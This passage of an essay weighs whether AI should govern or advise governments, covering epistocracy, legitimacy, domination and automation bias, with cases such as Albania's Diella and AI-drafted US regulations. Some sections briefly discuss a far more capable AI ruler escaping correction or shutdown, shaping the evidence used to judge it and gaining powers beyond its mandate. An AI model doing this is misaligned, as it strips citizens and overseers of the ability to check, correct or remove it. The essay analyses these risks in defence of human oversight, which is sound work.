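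The best answer on Hayek's side is that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people choose, object or bargain. Suppose the council asks a mother whether she would accept a school day that starts an hour later. She says no because of her shifts. Then, at a public meeting, her employer offers to move the shifts if the school opens a breakfast room, and she agrees. A survey the week before couldn't have found that she would accept this deal, because nobody had thought of it. Or parents may object so strongly to visits from council officials that someone suggests sending the school nurse instead.

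A sufficiently good model might have come up with the breakfast room and predicted that the mother would accept. That would be useful, but the prediction would need checking against her actual choice, and the simulated people in Li and Ji's study were least realistic in how they acted. People also have reasons to misreport what they want to anyone handing out money. Residents asked what a new bus route is worth to them may exaggerate if somebody else is paying. They have less reason to exaggerate when choosing the bus means giving up lower taxes.

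Hayek's argument gives the council only limited support, though. His remedy was the market, and a vote every few years conveys very little about anyone's circumstances. A council that imposes one truancy scheme on the whole city is also planning centrally, on a smaller scale. The argument supports giving families a choice, for example between a visit, a phone call and a bus pass, and an AI could help the council learn from what they choose.

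### Are political questions too ambiguous for an AI?

The philosopher Daniel Innerarity goes further. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), he argues that AI by its nature cannot take over politics, however far the technology develops. Algorithms, he says, follow "if… then" rules and produce binary answers. They can solve a problem someone has already defined, but can't question whether the definition makes sense. Political questions are ambiguous, and much of politics consists of arguing about what the problem is.

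This is mostly wrong about current language models. They learn from text instead of following a decision tree that somebody wrote, and they can give a range of probable effects, as the models in Vivalt's test did. The agents in the Zurich project choose their own research questions. When asked how to reduce truancy, a current model can point out that truants include children who are looking after a parent, children who are afraid of school and teenagers who would rather be at work, and that each group may need something different.

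AI systems still handle ambiguity unreliably. Gao and Xiao's agents gave opposite answers to a vague question about trading because they read it differently, and Hall's model reversed its advice after small changes in wording. Better training or a second question might fix these weaknesses, so they don't support a claim of impossibility.

Innerarity has a better argument that doesn't depend on how algorithms work. He writes that politics begins when people have learned everything they can and consulted the experts, and it still isn't clear what to do: "Democracy exists because of not knowing." The council's choice between home visits and youth clubs is like this, and more computing power won't settle it. But the argument applies equally to human experts, so it gives no reason to think that people would judge the matter more accurately than an AI.

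It also limits Condorcet's theorem, which applies only where there is a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of a presidential election, in which voters may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. If some of the 101 residents are voting on whether home visits save money and others on whether they are kind, neither the assembly nor the model has a defined accuracy, so the 84% figure doesn't apply. Somebody first has to settle which question the vote is about. A model can list the possible questions and answer each one, but choosing between them is already part of the decision.

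## If an AI judges better, does it have the right to decide?

Suppose the arguments for the crowd all fail, and a model judges better than the council, even counting the council's staff, public meetings and elections. The model is better at predicting what home visits will do, and at deciding whether they are worth more than youth clubs, if that question has a right answer. Residents could still ask what gives it the right to decide.

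People often judge a question correctly without having the right to decide it. A parent fined under a foolish truancy bylaw has to pay because the council had the standing to pass it. A retired teacher with a far better truancy policy can't fine anybody. Philosophers call this standing legitimacy, and they disagree about where it comes from. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists the usual justifications for democracy: it makes the use of power legitimate, it shares power in a way that reflects people's moral equality and protects them from domination, and it draws on what many people know. Superior judgement directly addresses only the last of these.

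### The case for rule by the better judge

Epistocracy, or rule by the better judges, is an old idea. Plato wanted philosophers to govern, and John Stuart Mill wanted educated people to have extra votes. Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, is its best-known living defender. He compares the electorate to a jury. A defendant has a strong complaint if the jurors ignored the evidence, whatever the verdict. An election also imposes its result by force on people who may have voted against it, and Brennan thinks they too have a right to competent decision-makers. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* he grants that epistocracy isn't perfectly just, but argues that it is less unjust than universal suffrage and probably produces more just results. Democracies already apply a weak version of the principle by not letting children vote.

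Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the general argument in four steps, which he takes from the American philosopher David Estlund, a critic of epistocracy:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and the legitimacy of a procedure depends on reaching them.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at identifying these outcomes.
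3. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people hold all or most of the power.
4. So legitimate decisions are more likely when power lies with an elite of good judges.

If an AI takes the place of the elite, the second step is true by assumption, and the dispute is about whether better outcomes are enough to confer legitimacy. Danaher doubts that they are. He points out that someone who cared only about outcomes might have to approve of an inquiry that treated witnesses cruelly if the cruelty made its findings more accurate.

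*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) gives the fullest defence of AI rule. Sætra imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin, which takes in goals and constraints and returns decisions. Rigorous tests show that the box makes much better policy than human experts, with no major errors so far, but nobody can work out how it does this. Sætra argues that politics should first settle a society's basic values, that society should then adopt the policies that best serve them, and that an AI like the box would find those policies better than people would. He concludes that the AI should have the power to find and enact them. He calls this technocracy because people still choose the goals. In the truancy case, residents would debate what a day in school is worth, and the machine would choose and run the scheme.

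Sætra doesn't think current AI could do this. He asks what would be wrong with AI doing it if it could, and he answers five objections.

| Objection | Sætra's answer |
|---|---|
| People need political activity in order to live well | Few citizens make policy now, and more could join a debate about basic values |
| People won't accept a government in which they take no part | They would choose its goals, and could help to design the algorithms |
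| Computers shouldn't make decisions that affect people's wellbeing | That would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance |
| Nobody can follow the machine's reasoning | Politicians can't follow their economists' reasoning either, and can judge both by results |
| Nobody is accountable for its mistakes | The law could hold the producers responsible, or a human council could supervise the machine |

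The reply about brakes answers an overly broad objection, but it does little to answer the narrower worry that a machine shouldn't decide whose interests give way to whose. The second reply depends on separating goals from means, and Sætra himself concedes that technical questions are also political. The goal "reduce absence" doesn't specify whether the machine's workers may knock on doors at seven in the morning, or question a child without a parent present. Residents could try to specify the value of everything a scheme might affect, but then they would be doing most of the politics themselves. If they leave the goals vague, the machine makes many of the value judgements.

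Sætra's support is also conditional. The system would need backups and human supervision, partly because COVID-19 threw off many models that had learned from normal behaviour. People would have to keep democratic control of society's direction. For-profit companies build real AI systems, so he thinks these need closer monitoring than a hypothetical box that fell from the sky. According to a later summary from the University of Oslo, he believes that people who value human involvement in politics may need to develop new and stronger defences of it.

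### Authority as a service

A more general defence of AI rule can start from Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher behind the theory of preemption. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority exists to help the people under it. *The Service Conception* gives its central condition, the normal justification thesis: a person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she let the authority's commands guide her. Raz adds that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself.

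Suppose that in a drought each household ought to use no more than its fair share of water, whether or not anyone orders it to. If households stay within their share six weeks out of ten by guessing and nine out of ten by following a model's weekly limit, the model meets Raz's central condition for authority over water use. The model might also be better than people at choosing their spouses, but most people would say they should make that choice themselves, even if they make it badly.

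*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) identifies two practical requirements in Raz's account. An authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to tell what these require without reweighing the underlying reasons. An order to use water fairly fails the second requirement, whereas a limit of 300 litres a day meets both. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns of a different failure: superhuman AI agents might write laws that people can't follow in practice. Such laws wouldn't help anyone do what they ought to do.

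People must also be able to know that the authority is legitimate. Placani treats this condition as a weakness of Raz's theory in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Households can see whether the reservoir is holding up but not whether a pension law will prevent poverty in 2065, so Raz's view would give an AI authority mainly over matters on which people can test it. Rost regards this as the most promising route to legitimate AI rule, but expects it to narrow as AI becomes more capable, because a far more capable AI ruler could shape the figures people use to judge it.

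It is also doubtful whether the service conception describes political authority at all. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. If two councils issued identical truancy rules, but one was elected and the other was installed by a gang that seized the town hall, parents who obeyed either council would do equally well by their children. Yet most people would say that only the elected council had the right to be obeyed. Raz could answer that when people choose their rulers, deciding for themselves matters more than deciding correctly. If he does, his theory gives the AI no right to rule until someone has settled whether that is true.

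### Why an expert is not yet a boss

A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbours should eat, but she can't order them to eat it. Estlund calls the step from superior knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, first published in 2003, he asks whether the only objection to giving well-educated people more votes is that they would favour themselves, and what would be left to say if that danger disappeared. This is close to what supporters of AI rule promise. His argument runs roughly as follows:

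1. Knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone authority over them.
2. Authority needs a justification that every qualified point of view can accept, where "qualified" leaves out only unreasonable views.
3. For any proposed group of superior judges, some qualified point of view would reject the claim that these are the people who know best.
4. So no such group has authority on the strength of its knowledge.

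Estlund grants that some people know better, but denies that they can establish this to everyone's reasonable satisfaction. A public test record would weaken this third step. If a model had predicted the results of two hundred attendance trials better than anyone else, a resident could hardly reasonably deny that it was good at this. But nobody can compile such a record on whether the city owes more to its average pupil or to its most troubled ones, because there are no agreed answers to check the model's answers against. The third step therefore still looks sound when an AI judges values, but much weaker when it only finds the means to goals that people have set.

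AI could in principle manage every vehicle on the road, which no police force can do. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* holds that it would be hard to justify not using such power to share out burdens and benefits better, as long as everyone affected has good reason to accept the results.

Mulligan challenges Estlund's second step by arguing that if a reasonable objection can defeat epistocracy, it can also defeat democracy and every other plausible arrangement. A member of a permanent minority, for example, can reasonably object to majority rule. Estlund replies that equal votes need less justifying, since they don't rank anyone's judgement above anyone else's. That is a good answer to Mill, but it's less clear that it works against rule by an AI, because citizens would still rank equally with one another.

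Mulligan's criticism seems right about any theory that lets one reasonable objector veto a whole system of government, but it doesn't affect the first step. Even if nobody could reasonably object to the dietitian's expertise, she would still need another reason to be in charge of her neighbours' kitchens.

### Reasons that people can follow

The American philosopher John Rawls held that the use of political power must be justifiable in terms that citizens can understand and could reasonably accept. He called this public reason. Danaher applies a related idea to what he calls algocracy, a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do:

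1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is free space, so that very different products end up side by side. The workers know the company does this to save space and time, but none of them could find a particular book without the software. Danaher thinks this general understanding may be enough for a warehouse but not for a government. A parent who receives a fine must be able to examine and challenge the factors the system relied on, not just know that it reduces truancy.

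Danaher sees a real loss in using such systems, but he doesn't conclude that governments should abandon them. Governments would have to weigh the loss against the benefits. Such systems can help an understaffed tax office find evasion, and a carefully designed one might be less prejudiced than the officials it replaces.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of what the government owes them. If a mother can't appeal because she can't find out what counted against her, she is wronged by the loss of the appeal, not the opacity itself. On this view, an opaque system for timing traffic lights might be harmless. Volkov is probably right, but many of the rights people have against a government, including the right to appeal, are of little use unless it explains its decisions.

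The philosopher Seth Lazar explains why proof that the decision was right wouldn't be enough. His *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) distinguishes explaining a decision from merely justifying it. Suppose the mother receives conclusive evidence that she deserved the fine. That justifies the outcome, but it doesn't show that the procedure was proper or that the right people were in charge. The system might have used her medical records, which it had no right to see, or no one with the power to fine her might have approved its use. Lazar argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that when people exercise power without the authority to do so, those they rule are not collectively self-determining.

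Doctors do prescribe drugs that work for reasons nobody understands. Lazar replies that researchers can measure the accuracy of medical guidance over time with statistical studies and randomised trials, so the example supports tolerating opacity in similar cases but not far beyond them. It would cover the home visits but not a constitution. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also notes a practical problem, which is that decisions without comprehensible reasons look arbitrary to the public even when they are correct.

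How much of this a better AI could fix depends on why people can't follow its reasoning. Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools or permission to see the reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not understand. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, although its maker kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits, and judges couldn't let it determine the sentence. COMPAS was a simple statistical model, so publishing it would have solved the problem. (Sætra goes too far in the other direction when he suggests that AI is transparent so long as nobody hides anything. Billions of published numbers would be no help to the mother with the fine.)

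Incomprehensible reasoning would be much harder to deal with. A patient reader can get through a judge's 200-page opinion, but *Superintelligence and Law* raises the possibility of AI judges writing their reasoning in languages no human can decipher. It also suggests that AI might make the law more consistent, and so easier to live under. An AI ruler could explain its decisions simply in ordinary language, and for many laws that might be enough. But if it judged better because of considerations the simple explanation left out, citizens would be debating something other than the real reasons.

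### Equality that people can see

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democracy on equality. He holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way that those people can recognise. His argument can be applied to AI like this:

1. People disagree about justice, and each of them tends to judge from their own experience and interests.
2. Because of this, it isn't enough for a government to give everyone's interests equal weight. People must be able to see that it does.
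3. An equal vote is something everyone can see, while an AI's private weighing of interests is not.
4. So AI rule fails to treat people publicly as equals, even if its weighing is perfectly fair.

Sætra answers that AI rule might be more equal than any democracy. Everyone would be equally free to debate society's direction and no person would make policy, whereas today a few people make most of it. This argument has some merit, because a rich donor has more influence on the council than a night cleaner, even though each has one vote.

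A city could also check an AI for some kinds of unequal treatment more easily than it could check councillors. It could give the AI a thousand pairs of invented truancy cases that differ only in the parent's name or district, and publish any differences in the decisions. This would show whether the system treats like cases alike, but not whether it gives people equal weight when their cases differ, for example when a later school day would suit a surgeon but make a bus driver lose his shift.

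Sætra's answer has another weakness. The subjects of an absolute monarch are all equally powerless too, and few people would say that this achieves equality. One could reply that an AI isn't a person, so its subjects would have no human ruler above them, but that holds only if no person controls the AI. Danaher considers the possibility that the people who design these systems would hold the real power, and observes that the threat of algocracy would then become the older threat of epistocracy.

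### The kindly master

A slave whose master never interferes with him is still a slave. Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, uses cases like this to argue that freedom is the absence of domination, which he defines by what someone has the power to do to others, whether or not they ever do it:

1. People are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does.
2. A government avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control of it equally.
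3. Citizens couldn't control a ruler whose abilities far exceeded their own.
4. So such a ruler would dominate them, however kindly it behaved.

A reader's comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, questions how much this matters. The commenter says that most people are already far from political power and might live more freely under a "benevolent Emperor Claudius" than they do now. If freedom means having many options in life, that could well be true. Pettit would accept that the kind master's slave has a comfortable life with many options.

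Part of Pettit's objection is about risk. Suppose that a benevolent ruler has a 1% chance each year of going bad, perhaps after an update by the company that maintains it. The chance that this happens within fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If citizens can dismiss the ruler, they may suffer for a few years, but if they can't, the suffering could last indefinitely. A more reliable AI would reduce the 1%, and if people could verify that it was low enough, this part of the objection would be much weaker. Greater reliability would not answer the rest of the objection, which is that a person who lives well only because a ruler happens to be good has a lower standing than one who can say no.

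Rost warns that the obvious remedy, letting citizens switch the system off, may exist in law when nobody can use it in practice. A city that had dismissed its education staff ten years earlier would find it very hard to take back control of truancy policy, even if the system did not resist.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) uses Pettit's standard to argue against the milder proposal of replacing voting with an AI that works out what the public wants. Voting gives each person an equal share of control, while a system that reads people's preferences only takes those preferences into account. The paper adds that language models can't meaningfully answer for their decisions because they bear no moral responsibility for them. Holding the producers responsible, as Sætra suggests, would help people who want compensation, but it wouldn't give citizens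 more control over the next decision.

### Going round the public

Cristina Lafont, another political philosopher, calls proposals like these shortcuts, because they aim at better decisions by going round public debate. Her argument is roughly this:

1. People govern themselves only if they can come to accept the laws as their own, by debating them and trying to change one another's minds.
2. A shortcut asks them to obey its decisions whether or not anyone has persuaded them, and gives them no way to change those decisions.
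3. This is blind deference, and a people that defers blindly isn't governing itself.

Leaving the public out of a decision can also make a policy fail in practice, even if it is the best one in theory. For example, parents may not open the door to a home visitor if nobody has convinced them that the visits are a good idea.

Citizens often defer to their government, but they don't do so blindly, because they can object and vote it out. Hardly anyone has read the pension law that will decide their income in old age, for example. A defender of AI rule who cites this kind of deference therefore hasn't answered Lafont's point. A better reply is that an AI could join the debate, answer each resident's objections individually, and revise its plans when somebody had a good point. That would give the public a part in the decision again, provided that residents could also reject a plan the AI still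 recommended after hearing them.

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, examines whether a public vote to hand over power would give an AI the right to decide. He starts from a proposal to replace elected legislatures with groups of about 300 people chosen by lot, each responsible for one area of policy. Supporters say these groups would respond better to public opinion and govern better. Slater argues that if only those two things mattered, an AI that did both better than the groups should make the laws. He imagines such an AI, called Landru. Politicians follow its advice for years with good results. Then one of them departs from it, things go badly, and the angry public votes to let Landru decide everything from then on.

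Slater thinks authorisation is missing. An assistant who orders new furniture without asking has wronged her employer, even if he would have chosen the same furniture. If he has told her to make all such decisions from now on, she does him no wrong, but he still hasn't made them himself. The referendum on Landru is like that instruction, and it also binds people who were too young to vote in it. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, asks whether democracy would be required even if voters decided against it. Slater's solution, which stops short of AI rule, is for the community to authorise particular decisions, perhaps by voting on them, with an explanation good enough for people to know what they are authorising.

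Each citizen could instead have an AI representative that votes on their behalf, like the delegates Andy Hall proposes. Lazar and Manuali (2024) oppose this in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*. They note that models couldn't yet reliably predict what a person would decide, but they expect this to improve and object for other reasons. Some rule has to turn the representatives' judgements into a decision, and they doubt that the losers could reasonably be expected to accept the result. Losing voters would have to trust that a model had predicted millions of judgements correctly, whereas anyone can recount ballots. Citizens would also lose the value of taking part in the decision themselves.

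Their other reason is that people's preferences change when they deal with one another, as the mother's did when her employer offered to move her shifts. AI representatives that take preferences as given would miss such changes, and Lazar and Manuali suspect that a simulated debate would lack some of what makes real debate improve decisions. They conclude that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions but could do a lot of good in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. The concern about fixed preferences may weaken if models get better at predicting how people would respond to a new offer. The concern about taking part would remain, because a person whose words at a meeting were perfectly predicted would still not have taken part in it.

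### A people's own moral record

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to this form.

Goldstein's *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem* sorts the existing objections into four kinds, concerning knowledge, abuse, demographics and legitimacy. Several of them wouldn't apply here. Donahue's definition rules out the objection that a varied public may judge better than an educated few, and an AI that reliably made the correct decisions wouldn't abuse its power, as critics fear rulers will.

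The demographic objection has two versions. The first, which Gibbons discusses in *Are there demographic objections to democracy*, is that people who know a lot about politics may have other characteristics that spoil their judgement. The second, which *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* also rejects, is that giving some kinds of people more power helps those who are already well off. An AI belongs to no social class, and under its rule no citizen would have more votes than another. But a real system could have learned the prejudices of the people who wrote its training data, or serve the company that owns it, so it is clearer that these objections don't apply to Donahue's ideal ruler than that they don't apply to a real product. Donahue also doesn't claim that every objection fails to apply. Danaher's objection, for example, seems to apply to an AI at least as well as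 to human experts.

Donahue then offers an objection that holds even for the ideal ruler, which he calls the Collective Moral Achievement Objection. In outline:

1. A people, as distinct from the individuals in it, should have an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement.
2. No form of epistocracy provides this opportunity.
3. So epistocracy is fundamentally flawed, however good its decisions are.

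He sees this as a new reason to value democracy and as a guide to using digital technology in politics, no matter how good that technology becomes at finding correct answers.

Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its empire in 1833 might be an example of what he means. It followed decades of petitions, sugar boycotts and arguments in Parliament, and many British people still count it as something their country did. If an infallible AI had governed Britain since 1700 and banned slavery on its first day, individuals could still have been brave and generous, but the British people would have no such achievement.

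The same example shows the objection's limits. The people whom the early ban would have saved from slavery would have been right to prefer it, and it would be grotesque to tell them that the British needed time to improve. A people given the chance to do right may do wrong instead, and others often suffer for it. So the value of a collective record can't justify leaving serious injustices in place when an AI would end them. That value has more weight when the people making the record also bear the consequences, for instance when a city decides how much of its own comfort to give up for its poorest schools.

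It is also unclear how directly a people must act to earn the credit. In 1954 nine judges of the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. If that counts as an American achievement because Americans made and maintained the constitution, perhaps a people that built a just AI and kept it in power could claim some credit for what it did. The comparison is imperfect because other citizens brought the cases, and many more had to carry out the ruling against fierce resistance. But Donahue's objection to an AI is weaker the more its decisions depend on citizens in this way.

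Taking an AI's advice seems to leave people the opportunity to achieve something themselves. A city that learns from a model what justice requires, and raises its own taxes to comply when it could have ignored the advice, has done something creditable, unlike a student who copies the right answer. The objection therefore counts against delegating large moral decisions, but it carries little weight against delegating the timing of traffic lights, which nobody values as a national achievement.

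### Which checks fail together

Most of these objections assume that the ruler is much more capable than the people it governs. Rost examines how such a gap would affect six ordinary checks on power. He looks at each check first in a human institution, then imagines a superintelligent system with a limited constitutional mandate that people can suspend and must periodically renew. He assumes that the system is trying to do its job.

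| Check | Human example | What Rost expects with a far abler ruler | What a remedy would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS in Wisconsin | Citizens can't assess its reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers can't evaluate its answers | Technical progress |
| Correction and shutdown | Roman dictators | It accepts limits that it could overcome | Technical progress |
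| Freedom from domination | European Commission | Nobody can effectively contest it | New political theory |
| Limited scope | National parliaments' checks on EU law | Success keeps bringing it new powers | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | One failure affects everything | Better institutions |

In human institutions, one check can make up for another. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but legislators can question its governor, watch the inflation figures and appoint someone else. Rost argues that when the ruler is far more capable than the people it governs, legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination all weaken at once, because each depends on people being able to evaluate what the ruler does. Three independent checks that each miss 20% of bad decisions would all miss the same one only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), but that figure rises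 to 20% if they rely on the same ability and so always fail together.

Limits on the system's mandate could also weaken without anyone breaking a rule. Legislators who see it doing well may give it more to do, an emergency may lead to its use in new areas, and the boundaries between areas are already vague. A system in charge of truancy would soon show that absence depends on buses, housing and doctors' appointments, which would be a sensible reason to let it run those as well.

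Rost considers the charge that he guaranteed his result by applying democratic standards to a ruler he defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the standards aren't rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. That is true, but it only partly answers the charge. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the ruler well enough to sustain the checks, so some of the ruler's failures to meet the standards follow from the definition. Whether a real AI would reach that point, and on which subjects, is still an open question. It's often easier to check a decision than to make it. Plenty of legislators who couldn't set an interest rate can tell when prices have risen by 10%, though they would have far more trouble judging a plan to reorganise the whole economy. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge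 it by results.

### What a better AI would and would not fix

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides the reasons against epistocratic approaches into instrumental reasons (the approaches would have worse consequences) and non-instrumental reasons (the approaches are wrong whatever their consequences). Improvements in AI can remove most of the instrumental reasons. A system that was demonstrably accurate, unbiased and proof against misuse by its owner would largely remove the worries about prejudice and abuse, as well as the part of Pettit's objection that concerns risk.

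Transparency would help with some of the other objections. If the system gave its real reasons in terms that people could follow, it would meet much of Danaher's objection, though he also requires that people can take part. It would also help Christiano's citizens see how much weight their interests got, and help Slater's citizens know what they were authorising. This works only while people can understand the reasons, so some of these benefits could be lost if more capable systems had more complex reasons.

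Neither improvement answers the objections about who decides. A dietitian who explains her advice well still has no right to decide what her neighbours eat. Citizens who understand every decision of a ruler they can't dismiss are still under that ruler's power. Lafont's citizens would still have no way to change the law, and Donahue's people would still be watching someone else do the right thing. A more capable AI makes some of these problems worse, because it is harder to control and leaves less for people to accomplish themselves. Only giving people back the power to decide would answer these objections, but none of them is a reason not to ask the model for advice.

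These objections matter more in some cases than in others, and they don't determine how much worse than an AI a council may do before its residents should give up their say. Many people would gladly accept truancy half a percentage point higher to keep their say, but few would insist on keeping it if hundreds of children died each year from mistakes that an AI would have avoided.

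## If officials keep the final say, is the decision still theirs?

Most people who want governments to use AI propose a milder arrangement than AI rule, in which a model makes recommendations and an official decides. In principle, this answers many of the objections about the right to rule, because the council still votes and residents can still vote the council out. Whether it does so in practice depends on how officials use the recommendations. If a truancy officer has one afternoon to review 300 files and approves every visit the system proposes, the council has in effect delegated the decision to the system without anyone having voted to do so.

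### Who decided what in four cases

In Albania, the best-known case, officials seem to have delegated less than the headlines suggested. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister in charge of public procurement, the state's contracts with private firms. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quoted his promise of tenders "100 percent free from corruption". But the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for the system. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that an AI minister has no basis in the constitution, which assumes that ministers are people who answer to citizens.

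Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services, and a year later it was still a chatbot. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, quotes an IT expert who knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. (The court case concerns an actor who says the government used her face and voice for the minister without her consent.)

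As far as anyone outside the government can tell, people still award Albania's contracts, though Rama has described Diella's role in different ways. In one speech, according to Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*, he said the government was putting the whole procurement process into the hands of AI, with most of it "not involving humans". Media and Information Agency's *30th Anniversary of Public Procurement in Albania Marks Reflection on Achievements*, an official account of a speech on the same theme, reports that he promised Diella would not operate without oversight and auditors would be able to check every step. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still said that Diella would "eventually" help evaluate tenders, and noted that the government had not fully explained how. On 17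 November, according to 24 Orë's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara, Rama*, he presented a new system of centralised purchasing overseen by Diella. RTSH's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) announced that a second assistant, Gjoni, is due to join Diella soon.

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the southern Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write a bylaw that would stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged, the council passed it unanimously, and he told his colleagues where it came from only after it had become law. He said they wouldn't even have voted on it if they had known. The councillors did decide, in the sense that they could read the short text and judge whether they liked it. But whoever writes the first draft chooses which options other people get to consider, and according to Rosário,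 ChatGPT's draft included ideas he hadn't thought of, such as a deadline for the city to replace a meter.

American agencies have gone further, and with longer texts. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini draft its regulations, and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told staff that rules needed only to be "good enough", not perfect or even very good. Officials would still check and sign each rule. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used AI to look for regulations to repeal. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the housing department had used the tool to reach decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, or more than a hundred per working day. An employee said the tool had misread the law in several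 places. Federal use of generative AI grew ninefold between 2023 and 2024, according to an official report cited in The Bagpipe's *First AI Minister Appointed in Effort to Curb Human Corruption*.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, probably gave up the least control over his decisions. He told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he quite often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, for example on what others had done or whether the government should think the complete opposite. He named no decision that a chatbot had changed. Critics objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT, though they hadn't voted for his human aides either. The bigger problem is that other people have little to examine. A committee can question an aide who gives bad advice, but a private chat may leave nothing in the official record.

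A person made the formal decision in all four places, so a human signature is poor evidence of who made the judgement. Knowing whether that person would have noticed a bad recommendation would be more informative.

### Do officials follow advice too readily?

Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine despite warning signs from other sources. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three studies in the Netherlands, two of the public and one of 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a staffing decision about teachers and saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In all three studies, they followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

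The experiments also tested for selective adherence, in which people accept advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. Members of the public were more likely to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were wary because of a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. If so, civil servants may become more prone to selective adherence as memories of the scandal fade.

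Officials have sometimes caught mistakes at work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a computer's risk score for each family. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. The staff were less likely to go along with a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with other records. A councillor who reads a model's estimate for pension reform has no similar information to check it against.

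*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. For randomly chosen arrested people, the judge saw a score that estimated how likely they were to miss court or commit another crime. Seeing the scores didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail. Decisions based on the scores alone would have been worse than the judge's, so the court was right not to defer to them.

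These systems all produced a score. A language model also gives arguments and can answer objections, so findings about scores may understate its influence. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) had American Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with a chatbot, which for some participants had a liberal or conservative slant. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money between services such as education and public safety. Their choices moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it opposed their own party's. Of these experiments, this is the closest to how a councillor uses a chatbot, although the participants weren't officials and had no stake in the budget, and a real mayor would also hear from the police chief and the teachers.

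In the tests by Berger, Analytis and colleagues described earlier, however, people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only about a third of the time. So officials trust machines too much in some cases and too little in others, and they seem to do best when they have information of their own.

A council can't tell how well its staff use a system's advice by counting how often they overrule it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations about families and 100 are wrong. One officer overrules 50 of them, 45 wrong and 5 right, which leaves 60 bad decisions. Another overrules 50 roughly at random, 5 wrong and 45 right, which leaves 140. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second leaves more bad decisions than approving everything would. The council could tell the officers apart by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations and withdrawing them before they took effect. Airports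 similarly project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanners.

Officials can also lose the ability to notice errors. In *Automating Anticorruption?*, Ceva and Jimenez Garcia warn that public officeholders may be unable to account for a process that depends on an opaque algorithm, and that automation may weaken their direct engagement with how their institution works. An officer who hasn't read a file for three years can't explain to a mother why the worker came to her door, and won't notice that the visits have stopped helping.

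### What citizens accept

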